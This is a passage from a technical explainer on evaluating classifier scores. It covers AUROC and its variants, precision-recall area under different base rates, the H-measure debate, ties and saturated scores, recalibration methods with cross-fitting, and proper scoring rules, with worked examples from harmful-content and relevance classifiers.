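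*Partial AUROC* measures the area under the ROC curve over only the false positive rates that matter, for example from 0 to 5%. Dividing it by the width of the range gives the average true positive rate in that range, which is 0.200 for A, 0.348 for the original B and 0.155 for B with the ceiling. Like the full area, it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The evaluator should choose the range before seeing the curves, because if they cross, the choice of range can determine which model scores higher.

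Even these partial areas slightly overstate performance, because they include the area under the straight lines between points. A has no threshold with a false positive rate between 0 and 5%, so reaching 2.5% would mean flagging a random half of A's top row. If that is not acceptable, recall at a fixed false positive rate is a more realistic measure.

### Precision-recall area and the base rate

A *precision-recall curve* plots precision against recall. A common way to compute the area under it is to multiply the recall gained at each step by the precision at that step and add up the products. This gives 0.509 for A and 0.651 for B. Random scores would get about 0.20, the base rate. Applying a strictly increasing map to a model's scores doesn't change this area either.

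The area under the precision-recall curve depends on the base rate. Suppose every row had ten times as many negatives, so that only 2.4% of the cases were positive. Both ROC curves would stay the same, because each rate is a share of one class, but the precision-recall areas would fall to 0.107 for A and 0.191 for B. At B's top score, 110 of 410 flagged cases would be positive, so precision would drop from 79% to 27%. A person reading the flagged messages would notice the difference, but AUROC would not change. This is why the usual advice is to look at precision and recall when negatives dominate, as Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning's Razor*.

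When two models are scored on the same cases, the base rate is the same, so either area allows a fair comparison. Across datasets, precision-recall areas can mislead because they depend on the base rate. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, found areas from 0.78 to 0.98 on benchmarks where 62–66% of the cases were positive. They subtracted the base rate π and divided by 1 − π, so that random scores get 0 and perfect ones get 1, and the range widened to 0.41–0.95. The normalised area still depends on the base rate. In the example with ten times the negatives, A's would fall from 0.39 to 0.09 and B's from 0.56 to 0.17.

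*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves that when base rates differ enough between two groups, precision-recall area favours improvements in the group with the higher rate. A developer who uses it to choose a model may therefore get one that ranks high-risk patients well but ranks positives among low-risk patients poorly. The paper advises against using the measure where fairness between groups matters.

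### Does AUROC weigh errors differently for each model?

AUROC is appealing partly because users don't have to decide which errors are worse. Hand argued that it still implicitly weights the errors against each other, and that the weighting differs from model to model.

Suppose a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. If the scores are true probabilities, the cheapest policy is to flag every case that scores above c. With base rate π, the average cost per case is

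L(c) = c(1 − π) × false positive rate + (1 − c)π × (1 − true positive rate)

with both rates taken at the threshold c. An evaluator who doesn't know c can average L(c) over its plausible values, with a weight for each. Hand showed that if the weights follow the distribution of the model's own scores, the average cost is 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC). The reason is that a share c of the cases with score c are positive. Multiplying the weight by c therefore gives the distribution of the positives' scores, and the first term becomes π(1 − π) times the chance that a random negative outscores a random positive. The second term comes to the same amount.

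AUROC therefore weights the relative severity of misses and false alarms differently for models with different score distributions. In the example, replacing each score with its observed frequency makes the scores true probabilities on these cases. A's bottom row holds 37.5% of the cases, 15 positives and 360 negatives, so its AUROC puts 37.5% of the weight on a miss being 24 times as bad as a false alarm. B's AUROC puts 36.8% of the weight on a miss being 45 times as bad. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller by comparing the numbers without their units.

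Hand's alternative, the *H-measure*, uses the same weights for every model. The default in 2009 was 6c(1 − c), which is highest where the two errors are equally bad and falls to zero where only one of them matters. H is the fraction by which a model reduces the average loss compared with a model that can't separate the classes. It is 0.26 for A and 0.43 for B, so it ranks B higher, as AUROC does. The two measures always agree on the ranking when one model's ROC curve lies above the other's.

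When ROC curves cross, AUROC and H can rank two models differently. Hand built two classifiers for a small set of bank customers, one from personal details such as age and number of children, the other from housing costs and debts. The second had a higher AUROC than the first (0.591 against 0.567) but a lower H (0.035 against 0.038). Such reversals can therefore happen with real data, but both classifiers were close to guessing and their H values differed by only 0.003, so we can't infer much from this example about how often the choice of measure matters.

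Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the problem comes from Hand's assumption that users always pick the best threshold for their costs. Users may not know how to find it, and the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next. Flach and colleagues instead set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen case, independently of c, and gave all values of c equal weight. The expected cost is again a linear function of AUROC, but its coefficients now depend only on the base rate, so they are the same for every model. They also showed that H is a variant of an existing measure, the area under the cost curve, and called H's default weights no less arbitrary than uniform ones.

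Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, accept this derivation but reject its premise that every case's score is equally likely to be the threshold. That premise makes flagging 90% of people as plausible as flagging 10%, which nobody would want for a disease that affects one person in two million. They recommend a new default weighting for H that peaks where c equals the base rate. With 20% positives, it gives the most weight to the assumption that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm.

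Both criticisms seem right, because careful users don't set thresholds at random and most real users don't set them perfectly. But the dispute matters less for ranking than it sounds, since both sides accept AUROC as a measure of how well scores separate the classes. They disagree about using it to summarise the decisions a model will lead to. For that purpose, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) recommend choosing a threshold-setting method that fits what is known about the intended use, then comparing the models' expected losses.

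Anyone who computes H for models on different scales should check how the software sets the threshold for each value of c. Hand's 2009 method uses the ROC curve and the base rate, so the scale doesn't affect it. The 2021 notes set the threshold equal to c, which treats the scores as if they were already probabilities. Applied to B's raw scores, that method would flag no cases when c is above 0.30, and B would again be penalized for its low scale.

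### Ranking well and being accurate in use

*Schroedinger's Threshold* (Opitz, 2024) tested whether AUROC predicts accuracy once someone picks a threshold. It covered 11 automatic measures of whether a generated text is faithful to its source, and nine datasets of summaries, dialogue and paraphrases. For each dataset, Opitz fitted a logistic curve to a measure's scores on the other eight, classified each text in the remaining dataset as faithful if its fitted probability was above 0.5, and recorded the accuracy. The three measures with the highest mean AUROC were ANLI, SummacZS and Q². ANLI is a large language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, SummacZS makes similar judgements sentence by sentence, and Q² generates and answers questions about the text.

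| | Mean AUROC (× 100) | Rank | Mean accuracy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 81.5 | 1 | 74.0% | 2 |
| SummacZS | 81.4 | 2 | 73.6% | 3 |
| Q² | 80.7 | 3 | 75.0% | 1 |

The winner changes, but the gaps are only about a point. Opitz also computed kappa, which corrects accuracy for chance agreement, and Q² and ANLI tie on it at 40.7.

One of the study's larger reversals in ranking probably comes from a flaw in accuracy as a metric. On a dataset called mnbm, the word-overlap measure BLEU ranked last by AUROC (49.3) and second by accuracy (89.8%). Four measures had exactly 89.8% accuracy, which is presumably the larger class's share of the dataset. If so, they put every text in that class, and their accuracy was high only because the class was large.

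The results on another dataset, summeval, are better evidence for Opitz's warning. One version of BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their words in context, had an AUROC of 77.2 there but an accuracy of 21.3%. It ranked the texts fairly well, but the threshold from the other datasets misclassified most of them. When Opitz fitted the curve on part of the same dataset, accuracy agreed with AUROC somewhat better. A good AUROC therefore means that a useful threshold may exist, but users still have to find it.

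Opitz suspected that a threshold is harder to find for some models because of how their scores are distributed. ANLI's scores were more concentrated at the two ends of the scale than Q²'s.

### Ties, few-valued scores and saturation

Counting a tie as half a win gives the same result, on average, as breaking ties at random. The choice of convention matters when there are many ties, and here they make up 21,200 of A's 160,000 pairs and 14,970 of B's. A would score 0.886 if all its ties counted as wins, and B would score 0.844 if all its ties counted as losses, so scoring the two models with programs that treat ties differently could change which one scores higher.

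The worst case is a model that returns only a verdict, because it has just two possible scores. Its AUROC is (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate)/2. An evaluator who mistakenly passes thresholded verdicts to an AUROC function gets the same value. With verdicts thresholded at 0.5, A would get 0.675 and B would get 0.5, and the method would lose its advantage.

Confidences that language models state in words come close to this. Sun and colleagues asked nine models for a yes-or-no answer and a confidence on three benchmarks, and kept 25 combinations of model and benchmark. Because a stated confidence refers to whichever answer the model chose, they first converted it into a probability of the positive class, much as Chu and colleagues did with token probabilities.

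They then considered an operator who accepts the model's answer when it is confident enough either way and sends the other cases to a person. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4o-mini's converted probabilities took only four values, two on each side of 0.5, so the operator had just two levels of confidence to choose from. A second score, which used logistic regression to combine the model's answers to ten sub-questions, gave 228 levels. The two scores ranked the cases about equally well, with areas under the precision-recall curve of 0.963 and 0.966.

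Across the 25 combinations, the stated confidence had a median of 6 levels and the combined score had a median of 228. But the combined score had the larger precision-recall area in only 4 combinations, and it needs ten calls to the model for each case. Asking for confidences with three decimals made the ranking worse in all six combinations where Sun and colleagues tried it, once from 0.936 to 0.580. Extra levels therefore give an operator finer control without improving how well the model ranks cases. The number of distinct scores and the share of cases in the largest tie are worth reporting alongside the AUROC, because AUROC alone would not show the difference in levels.

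Classifiers that write out their reasoning before the verdict tend to produce *saturated* scores, which sit at the ends of the scale. Na compared a classifier that gives its score directly with a reasoning classifier trained on the same data. The two detected harmful responses almost equally well, with F1 scores of 77.3 and 76.6. But 99.8% of the reasoning classifier's scores were at 0 or 1, and at a false positive rate of 1% it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

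Na tested only one reasoning classifier, but Chegini and colleagues found the same problem more widely. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to detect unsafe text and ran it with and without reasoning. Reasoning generally raised accuracy, but at a false positive rate of 1%, average recall on the safety datasets was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without it. On one dataset, XSTest, the reasoning version caught 97.4% of the unsafe responses at the default threshold of 0.5 but none at a false positive rate of 1%.

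To see how this happens, Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token and measured the probability of "unsafe" at that point. For one harmless message, it rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. Harmless messages like this end up scoring as high as truly unsafe ones, or higher. Recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, so the drop in recall means the ranking got worse at the top of the list, and a monotone map cannot fix that. Combining the scores from both modes recovered much of the lost recall while keeping the gain in accuracy.

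Some ties come from rounding when software stores numbers. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, any probability above about 0.998 becomes exactly 1. Na ran all the models in this format, so rounding may account for part of the pile-up. Saving the logits at higher precision avoids these ties.

A coarse list of thresholds can cause a similar problem. Sun and colleagues applied 200 fixed thresholds to GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities, most of which were above 0.99. If at most 5% of the accepted answers could be wrong, the operator could accept between 0 and 5% of the cases, depending on the benchmark. Using a higher temperature to spread out the same scores raised this to 63–75%. This did not change the order of the cases, so exact thresholds on the original scores would have worked just as well.

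### Why raw scores should not share one curve

AUROC is unaffected by differences in scale only if each model has its own curve, so that its scores are compared only with each other. Suppose an evaluator instead pools A's 1,000 scores with B's 1,000 and draws a single curve. Half of the pairs then contain one score from each model, and the pooled AUROC of 0.842 describes neither model. Dividing B's scores by 100 would leave B's own AUROC at 0.891 but reduce the pooled AUROC to 0.678.

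Pooling cases from several domains or languages can make AUROC misleading even for a single model. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) explains that inconsistent rankings between groups can lower the overall AUROC even if the model ranks well within each group. *Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance* (2022) gives an example with six cases in three groups, where the overall AUROC is 8/9 but the average within groups is 2/3. Changing two scores so that one group is ranked perfectly lowers the overall AUROC to 7/9.

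Pooling can also make a useless model look good. Suppose a classifier only tells two sites apart, giving 0.6 to all 1,000 messages from a forum where half are harmful and 0.1 to all 1,000 from a homework site where 2% are. Within each site its AUROC is 0.5, because every pair is a tie. The pooled AUROC is 0.81, because most of the harmful messages come from the forum and most of the harmless ones from the homework site.

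A pooled curve is still the right one if the product will apply one threshold to all its traffic, because how the model ranks messages from different sites against each other then affects which ones the product flags. In that case, the test data should contain the sites in the same proportions as the real traffic, and the evaluator should also report the AUROC for each site.

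## Recalibrating each model's scores

Model B ranks the 1,000 messages better than model A, but its scores can't be read as probabilities, because 79% of the messages it scores at 0.30 are harmful. *Recalibration* corrects this. The evaluator uses cases with known labels to measure how often cases with a given score are positive, then fits a map that converts the model's scores into those frequencies. Each model needs its own map, because each model's scores are off in a different way.

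### Fitting on one part of the data and testing on another

A map nearly always looks better on the cases used to fit it than on new ones, so the evaluator has to keep the two apart:

1. Split the labelled cases at random into two halves, the same halves for both models. Cases that belong together, such as messages from one conversation, should go into the same half.
2. Fit one map per model on the first half.
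3. Freeze the maps, apply them to the second half, and measure the results there.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

Many evaluators use *cross-fitting* with the data split into five parts instead of two. They fit the recalibration map on four parts, apply it to the fifth, and rotate until every case has a recalibrated score from a map fitted without its label. Each map is then fitted on 80% of the data instead of half.

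Using separate data for recalibration matters when labels are scarce. *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (2026) used a total of 200 labelled cases to test a method that fits a flexible tree-based model and then corrects its remaining errors. When both stages learned from the same cases, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.332. Giving each stage its own half of the cases lowered it to 0.096, and five-fold cross-fitting lowered it to 0.076.

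The more flexible a map is, the more its error on the fitting data tends to understate its error on new data. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) recalibrated Laya, a small model that reads a text and a list of options and gives each option a probability. The paper sorted 1,065 synthetic questions into four groups by type and number of options, fitted a map for each group, and averaged the ECE over the groups. Before recalibration, the average was 0.143. Isotonic regression, a very flexible method, reduced it to exactly 0 on the fitting data but only to 0.108 with cross-fitting. Over ten random divisions of the data, isotonic regression's cross-fitted figure averaged 0.074, so the result from a single division is noisy. Temperature scaling, which has one adjustable number, got 0.074 on the fitting data and 0.073 with cross-fitting. *Assessing model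 calibration with boosting trees* (2026) applied isotonic regression to six models, which makes them calibrated on the fitting data by construction. On new data, a statistical test rejected calibration for three of the six.

ECE is also inflated in small samples, because the observed frequency in each bin is noisy. In Khan and Misri's simulations, perfectly calibrated scores could reach an ECE of about 0.05 on 681 cases and 0.20 on 25 cases by chance. Pooling the held-out scores from all the folds and computing one ECE is therefore better than averaging five values from small folds.

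Cross-fitting produces several maps per model, but a product uses only one. Evaluators usually fit this final map on all the labelled cases, so the cross-fitted result describes the fitting procedure rather than that particular map. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) similarly notes that its guarantee for cross-fitted error does not establish that a map merged from the folds is calibrated. An evaluator who needs assurance about the final map can test it on labelled cases kept out of the whole process.

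### Four kinds of map

Three of the common maps are straight lines on the logit scale. If z is the logit of the model's score, they are:

- base-rate correction: new logit = z + b
- temperature scaling: new logit = z / T
- Platt scaling: new logit = a·z + b

*Base-rate correction* is the shift described earlier for a base rate carried over from training, with b equal to logit(new base rate) − logit(training base rate). In addition to the assumptions given there, it assumes the scores were calibrated on the training mixture. If both base rates are known, it needs no labeled cases. If the new base rate is about 20%, estimating it from 1,000 randomly sampled labeled cases gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

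*Temperature scaling* assumes that the scores are too extreme, or not extreme enough, by a constant factor and are otherwise right. With more than two classes, the evaluator divides each class's logit by the temperature, T, before applying the softmax. The evaluator chooses the T that makes the true labels most probable, which is the same as minimising the average negative logarithm of their probabilities.

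An evaluator who has only the final probabilities can get the same effect by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. Rounded probabilities can make the fitted temperature unreliable, a problem that saving the raw numbers avoids. Khan and Misri's probabilities had four decimals, and in 99% of the questions with the most options, at least one option had a probability of exactly 0. Replacing these zeros with 0.000000001 gave a best temperature of 4.20 for those questions, while replacing them with 0.00005 gave 2.25. The fitted temperature therefore meant little, although the calibration error after cross-fitting hardly changed.

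*Platt scaling*, which John Platt devised in 1999 for support vector machines, adds an intercept to the slope. The slope a changes the spread of the scores and the intercept b changes their location, so Platt scaling can correct both faults that Van Calster and colleagues call "width" and "height". It assumes that a straight line on the logit scale is enough to correct the scores. Fitting it is ordinary logistic regression with the logit of the score as the only predictor.

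Before Platt scaling, the program must move scores of 0 or 1 slightly inwards, because their logits are infinite. *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of search models, sets the lowest score allowed at 0.000001, which is a logit of −13.8. Khan and Misri set it at 0.0001, or −9.2. If many scores are at the ends of the range, this limit affects the slope, so it should be the same for both models. The slope can also become extremely large when the scores separate the two classes almost perfectly. In one of Khan and Misri's groups, a simple fitting routine reached a slope of 79,820, and limiting the size of each step fixed the problem. Platt instead replaced the labels 1 and 0 with values slightly inside that range.

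*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never goes with a lower frequency of positives. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) states it as a least-squares problem. With the cases sorted by score, it finds values θ₁ ≤ θ₂ ≤ … ≤ θₙ that minimise

Σ wᵢ(θᵢ − yᵢ)²

where yᵢ is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one, and wᵢ is an optional weight.

The standard algorithm solves this by *pooling*. It starts with one block of cases for each distinct score and computes the share of positives in each block. If a block has a larger share than the next block up, the algorithm merges the two and recomputes the share. It repeats this until the shares never fall as the score rises. Suppose 6 of the 20 cases with a score of 0.20 are positive, but only 4 of the 20 with a score of 0.40. The shares, 0.30 and 0.20, are in the wrong order, so the algorithm merges the blocks, and all 40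 cases get a recalibrated probability of 10/40 = 0.25.

A block with only a few cases can easily be all positive or all negative, which makes its recalibrated score exactly 1 or 0. In Khan and Misri's smallest group, with 25 questions, this happened to every cross-fitted score. They recommend keeping the output between 0.02 and 0.98, or using temperature scaling for groups that small.

### The maps applied to model B

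The table below shows the four kinds of map applied to model B's scores, each fitted on all 1,000 cases. Fitting and judging a map on the same cases breaks the rule above, so the numbers only illustrate how the maps behave. B's training base rate is unknown, so the simple-shift column uses the b that fits best.

| B's score | Shift (b = 0.97) | Temperature (T = 1.34) | Platt (a = 1.76, b = 2.39) | Isotonic = observed frequency |
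|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Temperature scaling doesn't suit B because all of B's scores are below 0.5 and no temperature can move a score across 0.5, so the top row stays well below 0.79. The best temperature raises every score a little, which makes the bottom row worse. The shift gets the total number of positives right but leaves the top row too low and the bottom row too high. Platt scaling comes much closer, although it misses the top two rows by 0.08 and 0.10 because the true relation is curved.

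Isotonic regression replaces each of B's score levels with the frequency observed at that level. These frequencies already rise with the score, so the regression doesn't pool any levels. The same is true of A, whose scores barely change (0.70 becomes 0.67, for example).

With both models on this scale, B now beats A on hurried comparisons that had made it look worthless. At a threshold of 0.5, A still flags 120 messages and classifies 84% of all messages correctly. B now flags 140, of which 110 are harmful, and classifies 88% correctly. The gap between the mean scores for harmful and harmless messages has gone from 0.27 to 0.26 for A and from 0.16 to 0.43 for B. The overall mean no longer favours either model, because it matches the base rate of 0.20 for both.

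### How many labelled cases, and how many maps

Khan and Misri counted how many labelled questions per group each method needed to bring the average ECE below 65% of its raw value. Temperature scaling needed 10, Platt scaling 20 and isotonic regression 80. With 40 or more questions, Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling, and with 320 its average ECE was 0.046, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling. These counts are only a rough guide because they come from one small model on synthetic questions labelled by another language model.

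They also come from data in which about 70% of the answers were right, so even a small sample contained plenty of both right and wrong answers. If only 2% of messages are harmful, 80 random messages will include about one or two harmful ones, which is too few to fit anything except perhaps a shift. When positives are rare, the number of positives is a better guide to whether a sample is large enough than the total number of cases.

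A model sometimes needs more than one recalibration map. On questions with the most options, Laya's average confidence was 0.95, but only 72% of its answers were right. On questions with three to five options it was underconfident, with a confidence of 0.63 and an accuracy of 69%. These errors partly cancelled, so the ECE over all the questions was only 0.073. Using a single temperature raised the ECE to 0.173 because the groups needed opposite corrections, while using a separate temperature for each group lowered it to 0.039. An evaluator comparing two models on a mix of question types should look for such groups, and use the same groups for both models so that neither gets a more flexible correction.

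### What each map does to the ranking

In a two-class problem, base-rate correction, temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope are strictly increasing, so they leave the ROC curve and AUROC unchanged. (A negative slope would reverse the order. It means that higher scores went with fewer positives in the fitting data, which is a reason to check the labels and the model. Zhuang and colleagues allow only positive slopes.)

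Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two cases, but pooling creates ties. In the pooling example, the 20 cases at 0.40 and the 20 at 0.20 form 152 pairs of a positive from one level and a negative from the other. The model ranks 56 of them correctly. Pooling turns all 152 into ties, which count as 76 correct pairs, so AUROC rises on the fitting data. If the wrong order in that small sample was due to chance, the ties lose useful ranking information on new data. AUROC should therefore be calculated from the raw scores, which can also break the ties if a complete ranking is needed.

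With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change which cases have the most confident top answers, as an earlier example with four options showed. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with three classes:

| Raw numbers | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
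| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

In the second case, one alternative scores very close to the top option and the other scores far below it. Raising the temperature makes the distant alternative more probable, but the top option's probability falls further in the first case, where both alternatives have middling scores. A system that answers only its most confident cases would choose the first case at T = 1 and the second at T = 3.

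Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps matter very little because two cases change places only at isolated temperatures, but the cases stay swapped once the temperature has passed that point. A fitted temperature close to 1 passes few such points, while temperatures like the 8.7 and 10.9 that Mariya found for Qwen could pass many. Their experiments support their view better than this argument does. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, temperature scaling clearly improved calibration but left largely unchanged how well the models' scores separated correct answers from wrong ones. Averaging five separately trained networks improved both.

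Recalibrating each group of cases with its own map changes how cases from different groups rank against each other. In Khan and Misri's test, answering only when confidence was 0.9 or above covered 34% of the questions before recalibration, and 16% of those answers were wrong. After recalibration, it covered 29% of the questions and 5.8% of the answers were wrong, mainly because the overconfident answers to questions with many options now ranked lower.

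Cross-fitting can also change the order of the scores, and here the change is only noise, because each fold's map comes from slightly different data. One map might turn B's 0.30 into 0.75 and another into 0.82, so two messages that B scored equally are no longer tied. With finely graded scores, a message can even rank above one from another fold that had a slightly higher raw score. Computing AUROC on the raw scores avoids this too. If the recalibrated scores must be used, the evaluator can compute AUROC within each fold and average the results.

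### Less calibration error with the same operating points

*SIRF* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates that raw calibration can be a poor guide to which model is more useful. SIRF is a language model that classifies accounts on a Chinese content platform as risky, benign or borderline. Its developers trained it further on text about the platform's rules and then fine-tuned it on labelled accounts. The baseline was the same starting model with the same fine-tuning but without the extra training on rules. They tested both models on 1,000 accounts, using the probability of the verdict's first token as the score.

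| | Baseline | SIRF |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, raw scores | 0.128 | 0.176 |
| ECE after Platt scaling | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| ECE after isotonic regression | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| Recall of risky accounts at 95% precision | 56.2% | 71.3% |

SIRF has a worse raw ECE than the baseline. After Platt scaling, fitted on a random half of the accounts and tested on the other half, SIRF looks slightly better, and after isotonic regression the two are level. Differences of 0.01 or less on about 500 accounts are probably noise, so recalibration seems to have removed most of both models' calibration error and left no clear difference between them.

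Platt scaling is strictly increasing, so it didn't change recall at 95% precision, and SIRF led by 15 points both before and after recalibration. Wu and colleagues therefore kept the raw scores in their product, where operators set thresholds from each model's own distribution of scores. That is reasonable for a system that only needs a cut-off, but it would not be enough for one that shows users a probability or adds up expected harm.

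They also tried computing the score by adding up the first-token probabilities of all the labels in a class. Without any fitted map, this lowered ECE to 0.081 for the baseline and 0.086 for SIRF. Unlike Platt scaling, this method changed the order of the accounts, so its effect on recall needs a separate test.

### Are recalibrated scores comparable?

Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) claim in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* that calibration makes confidences from different models comparable. If so, an evaluator could directly compare A's 0.67 with B's 0.79 for the same message.

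Calibration results only partly support comparing models by their recalibrated scores. Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of an image classifier on held-out ImageNet images from 0.262 to 0.030. Platt scaling reduced the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, only from 0.183 to 0.090. With an average error of nine percentage points, a five-point difference between two models' confidences on an MMLU question means very little. Each result also covers only one model, so neither compares recalibrated scores between models.

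Hao and colleagues' experiments on dividing work between models are more relevant. They grouped questions by the small model's confidence and calculated, for each group, how much higher the large model's average confidence was. The small model answered the groups where this difference was smallest, and the large model answered the rest. With Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, recalibrated confidences gave a better trade-off between accuracy and use of the large model than raw ones on all five language datasets. On ImageNet, recalibration made hardly any difference because the small model was already well calibrated. This is decent evidence that recalibration makes averages over groups comparable, which is all the method requires.

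Recalibration does not make scores comparable case by case. A calibrated score is the frequency of positives among the cases that *that model* gives that score, and different models group the cases differently. Suppose a third model, C, gives 0.20 to every message. Like the earlier model that gave every image 0.5, C is perfectly calibrated but useless.

The same message could then get 0.67 from A, 0.05 from B and 0.20 from C, and all three could be calibrated. A's number describes the 120 messages in its top row, B's describes the 232 in its fourth row, and C's describes all 1,000. The highest number isn't necessarily based on the most information, and averaging the numbers may not give a calibrated probability. Combining A and B into one probability requires fitting a map that takes both scores as input and testing it on labelled cases.

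After recalibration, a given score corresponds to the same average outcome rate for every model, so a team can predict its workload by adding up any one model's scores.

### Whether a fitted map survives on new data

Recalibration assumes that new cases resemble those used for fitting. Zhuang and colleagues tested this with models that estimate whether a passage is relevant to a search query. The models included Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 whose vendor promises calibrated probabilities. They fitted a Platt map for each model on 2,257 query-passage pairs that human assessors had judged for a 2019 search evaluation. They then applied the maps unchanged to the 2020 evaluation, which used the same passage collection, the 2021 evaluation, which used a new one, and four collections from other domains. The table shows ECE before and after applying the map, and its last column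 gives the average over those four collections.

| Model | 2020 | 2021 | Four other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.198 → 0.118 | 0.211 → 0.100 | 0.175 → 0.206 |
| FLAN-UL2 | 0.204 → 0.112 | 0.248 → 0.124 | 0.124 → 0.179 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.451 → 0.135 | 0.503 → 0.108 | 0.227 → 0.181 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 0.212 → 0.105 | 0.291 → 0.121 | 0.186 → 0.191 |
| monoT5-3B | 0.246 → 0.132 | 0.359 → 0.177 | 0.177 → 0.095 |

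The maps improved every model's calibration in both later years. (The ECE of two further models, which Zhuang and colleagues did not run on the other collections, fell from about 0.2 to about 0.1.) Jev's raw scores needed recalibrating despite the vendor's promise, since only 66% of the 2021 pairs it scored above 0.9 were relevant. But an ECE around 0.1 is still substantial, and the recalibrated scores were still somewhat too high at high probabilities.

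On the other collections, the maps clearly improved two models and clearly worsened two others. Brier scores were similarly mixed. However, the definition of relevance changed along with the domain. In the yearly evaluations, a passage needed at least grade 2 on a scale from 0 to 3 to count as relevant, but in the other collections it needed only grade 1. A map fitted to lower overconfident scores under the strict definition may lower them too far under the looser one. The results show that a map can fail when both the material and the definition of a positive case change, but not how much each change contributed.

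A model also needs a new calibration map when its prompt changes. Jev's raw probabilities varied considerably with the wording of the question, but the wording mostly changed their scale. When Zhuang and colleagues fitted separate Platt maps for the original two-level wording and the assessors' four-level wording, the resulting probabilities were of almost the same quality.

Khan and Misri found a similar loss when they fitted temperatures on six of their seven question sets and applied them to the seventh. The average ECE fell from 0.143 to 0.099, compared with 0.073 when every set contributed to the fitting data, and calibration got worse on two of the seven sets. When they repeated the test on 33 versions of the model, recalibration helped 31 of them with random folds but only 21 with a whole set held out. A random split of one dataset therefore overstates how well a map will work on other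 data, and holding out a whole source is the better test whenever the data has several.

Even a superficial change in the text can worsen calibration. When Khan and Misri put the questions in capital letters, the average ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.260. A map fitted on the normal text lowered it to 0.169, and one fitted on the capitalised text lowered it to 0.116. An old map can be better than none, but a few hundred labelled cases from the new source are more useful. The evaluator can use them to compare the old map's average score with the actual share of positives, and to check the high and low scores separately. Shifting the logits is enough if only the base rate has changed, but the map needs refitting if the errors differ between high and low scores.

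## Scoring the probabilities themselves

AUROC ignores the values of the scores, and calibration ignores how well they separate the cases. Anyone who will use the numbers as probabilities needs a measure that covers both. A *scoring rule* gives each case a penalty that depends on the stated probability and the outcome, and the evaluator averages the penalties. For a stated probability p and an outcome y, which is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one, the two usual rules are:

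- Brier score: (p − y)²
- log loss: −ln p if y = 1, and −ln(1 − p) if y = 0

Lower is better for both. Both are also *strictly proper*, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define as follows: a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by stating its true belief, and any other number does worse. Suppose a message has a chance q of being harmful and the model states p. The expected Brier score is

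q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q. If q is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.33 for stating 0.9. For log loss, the slope of the expected penalty is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the minimum is again at p = q.

The absolute gap |p − y| is not a proper score. Its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q). When q is 0.6, this equals 0.6 − 0.2p, so the model minimizes the expected gap by stating 1 rather than 0.6.

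In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) explain that proper scoring rules measure probabilities by the quality of the decisions people make with them. As before, let the penalty be c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss, and let the user flag every case that scores above c. A negative case with score p then incurs a penalty of c whenever c is below p, which averages p²/2 over all values of c from 0 to 1. A positive case averages (1 − p)²/2. The Brier score is therefore twice the average penalty for a user who treats the scores as true probabilities and whose c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Weighting the values of c by 1/(c(1 − c)) instead gives exactly the log loss, so the log loss puts far more weight than the Brier score on uses where one error is much worse than the other.

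Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A positive case given a probability of 0.0001 gets a penalty of almost 1 under the Brier score and 9.2 under log loss. If the model had given it a probability of exactly 0, the model's log loss would be infinite, however good its other predictions were. Evaluators who use log loss therefore have to keep the probabilities away from 0 and 1, as for Platt scaling, with the same limits for every model.

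### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

On the 1,000 messages, model A's raw scores have a Brier score of 0.118 and a log loss of 0.380, compared with 0.129 and 0.387 for model B. Both models have better Brier scores than the 0.160 that would come from predicting the base rate of 0.20 for every message, and A seems slightly better than B.

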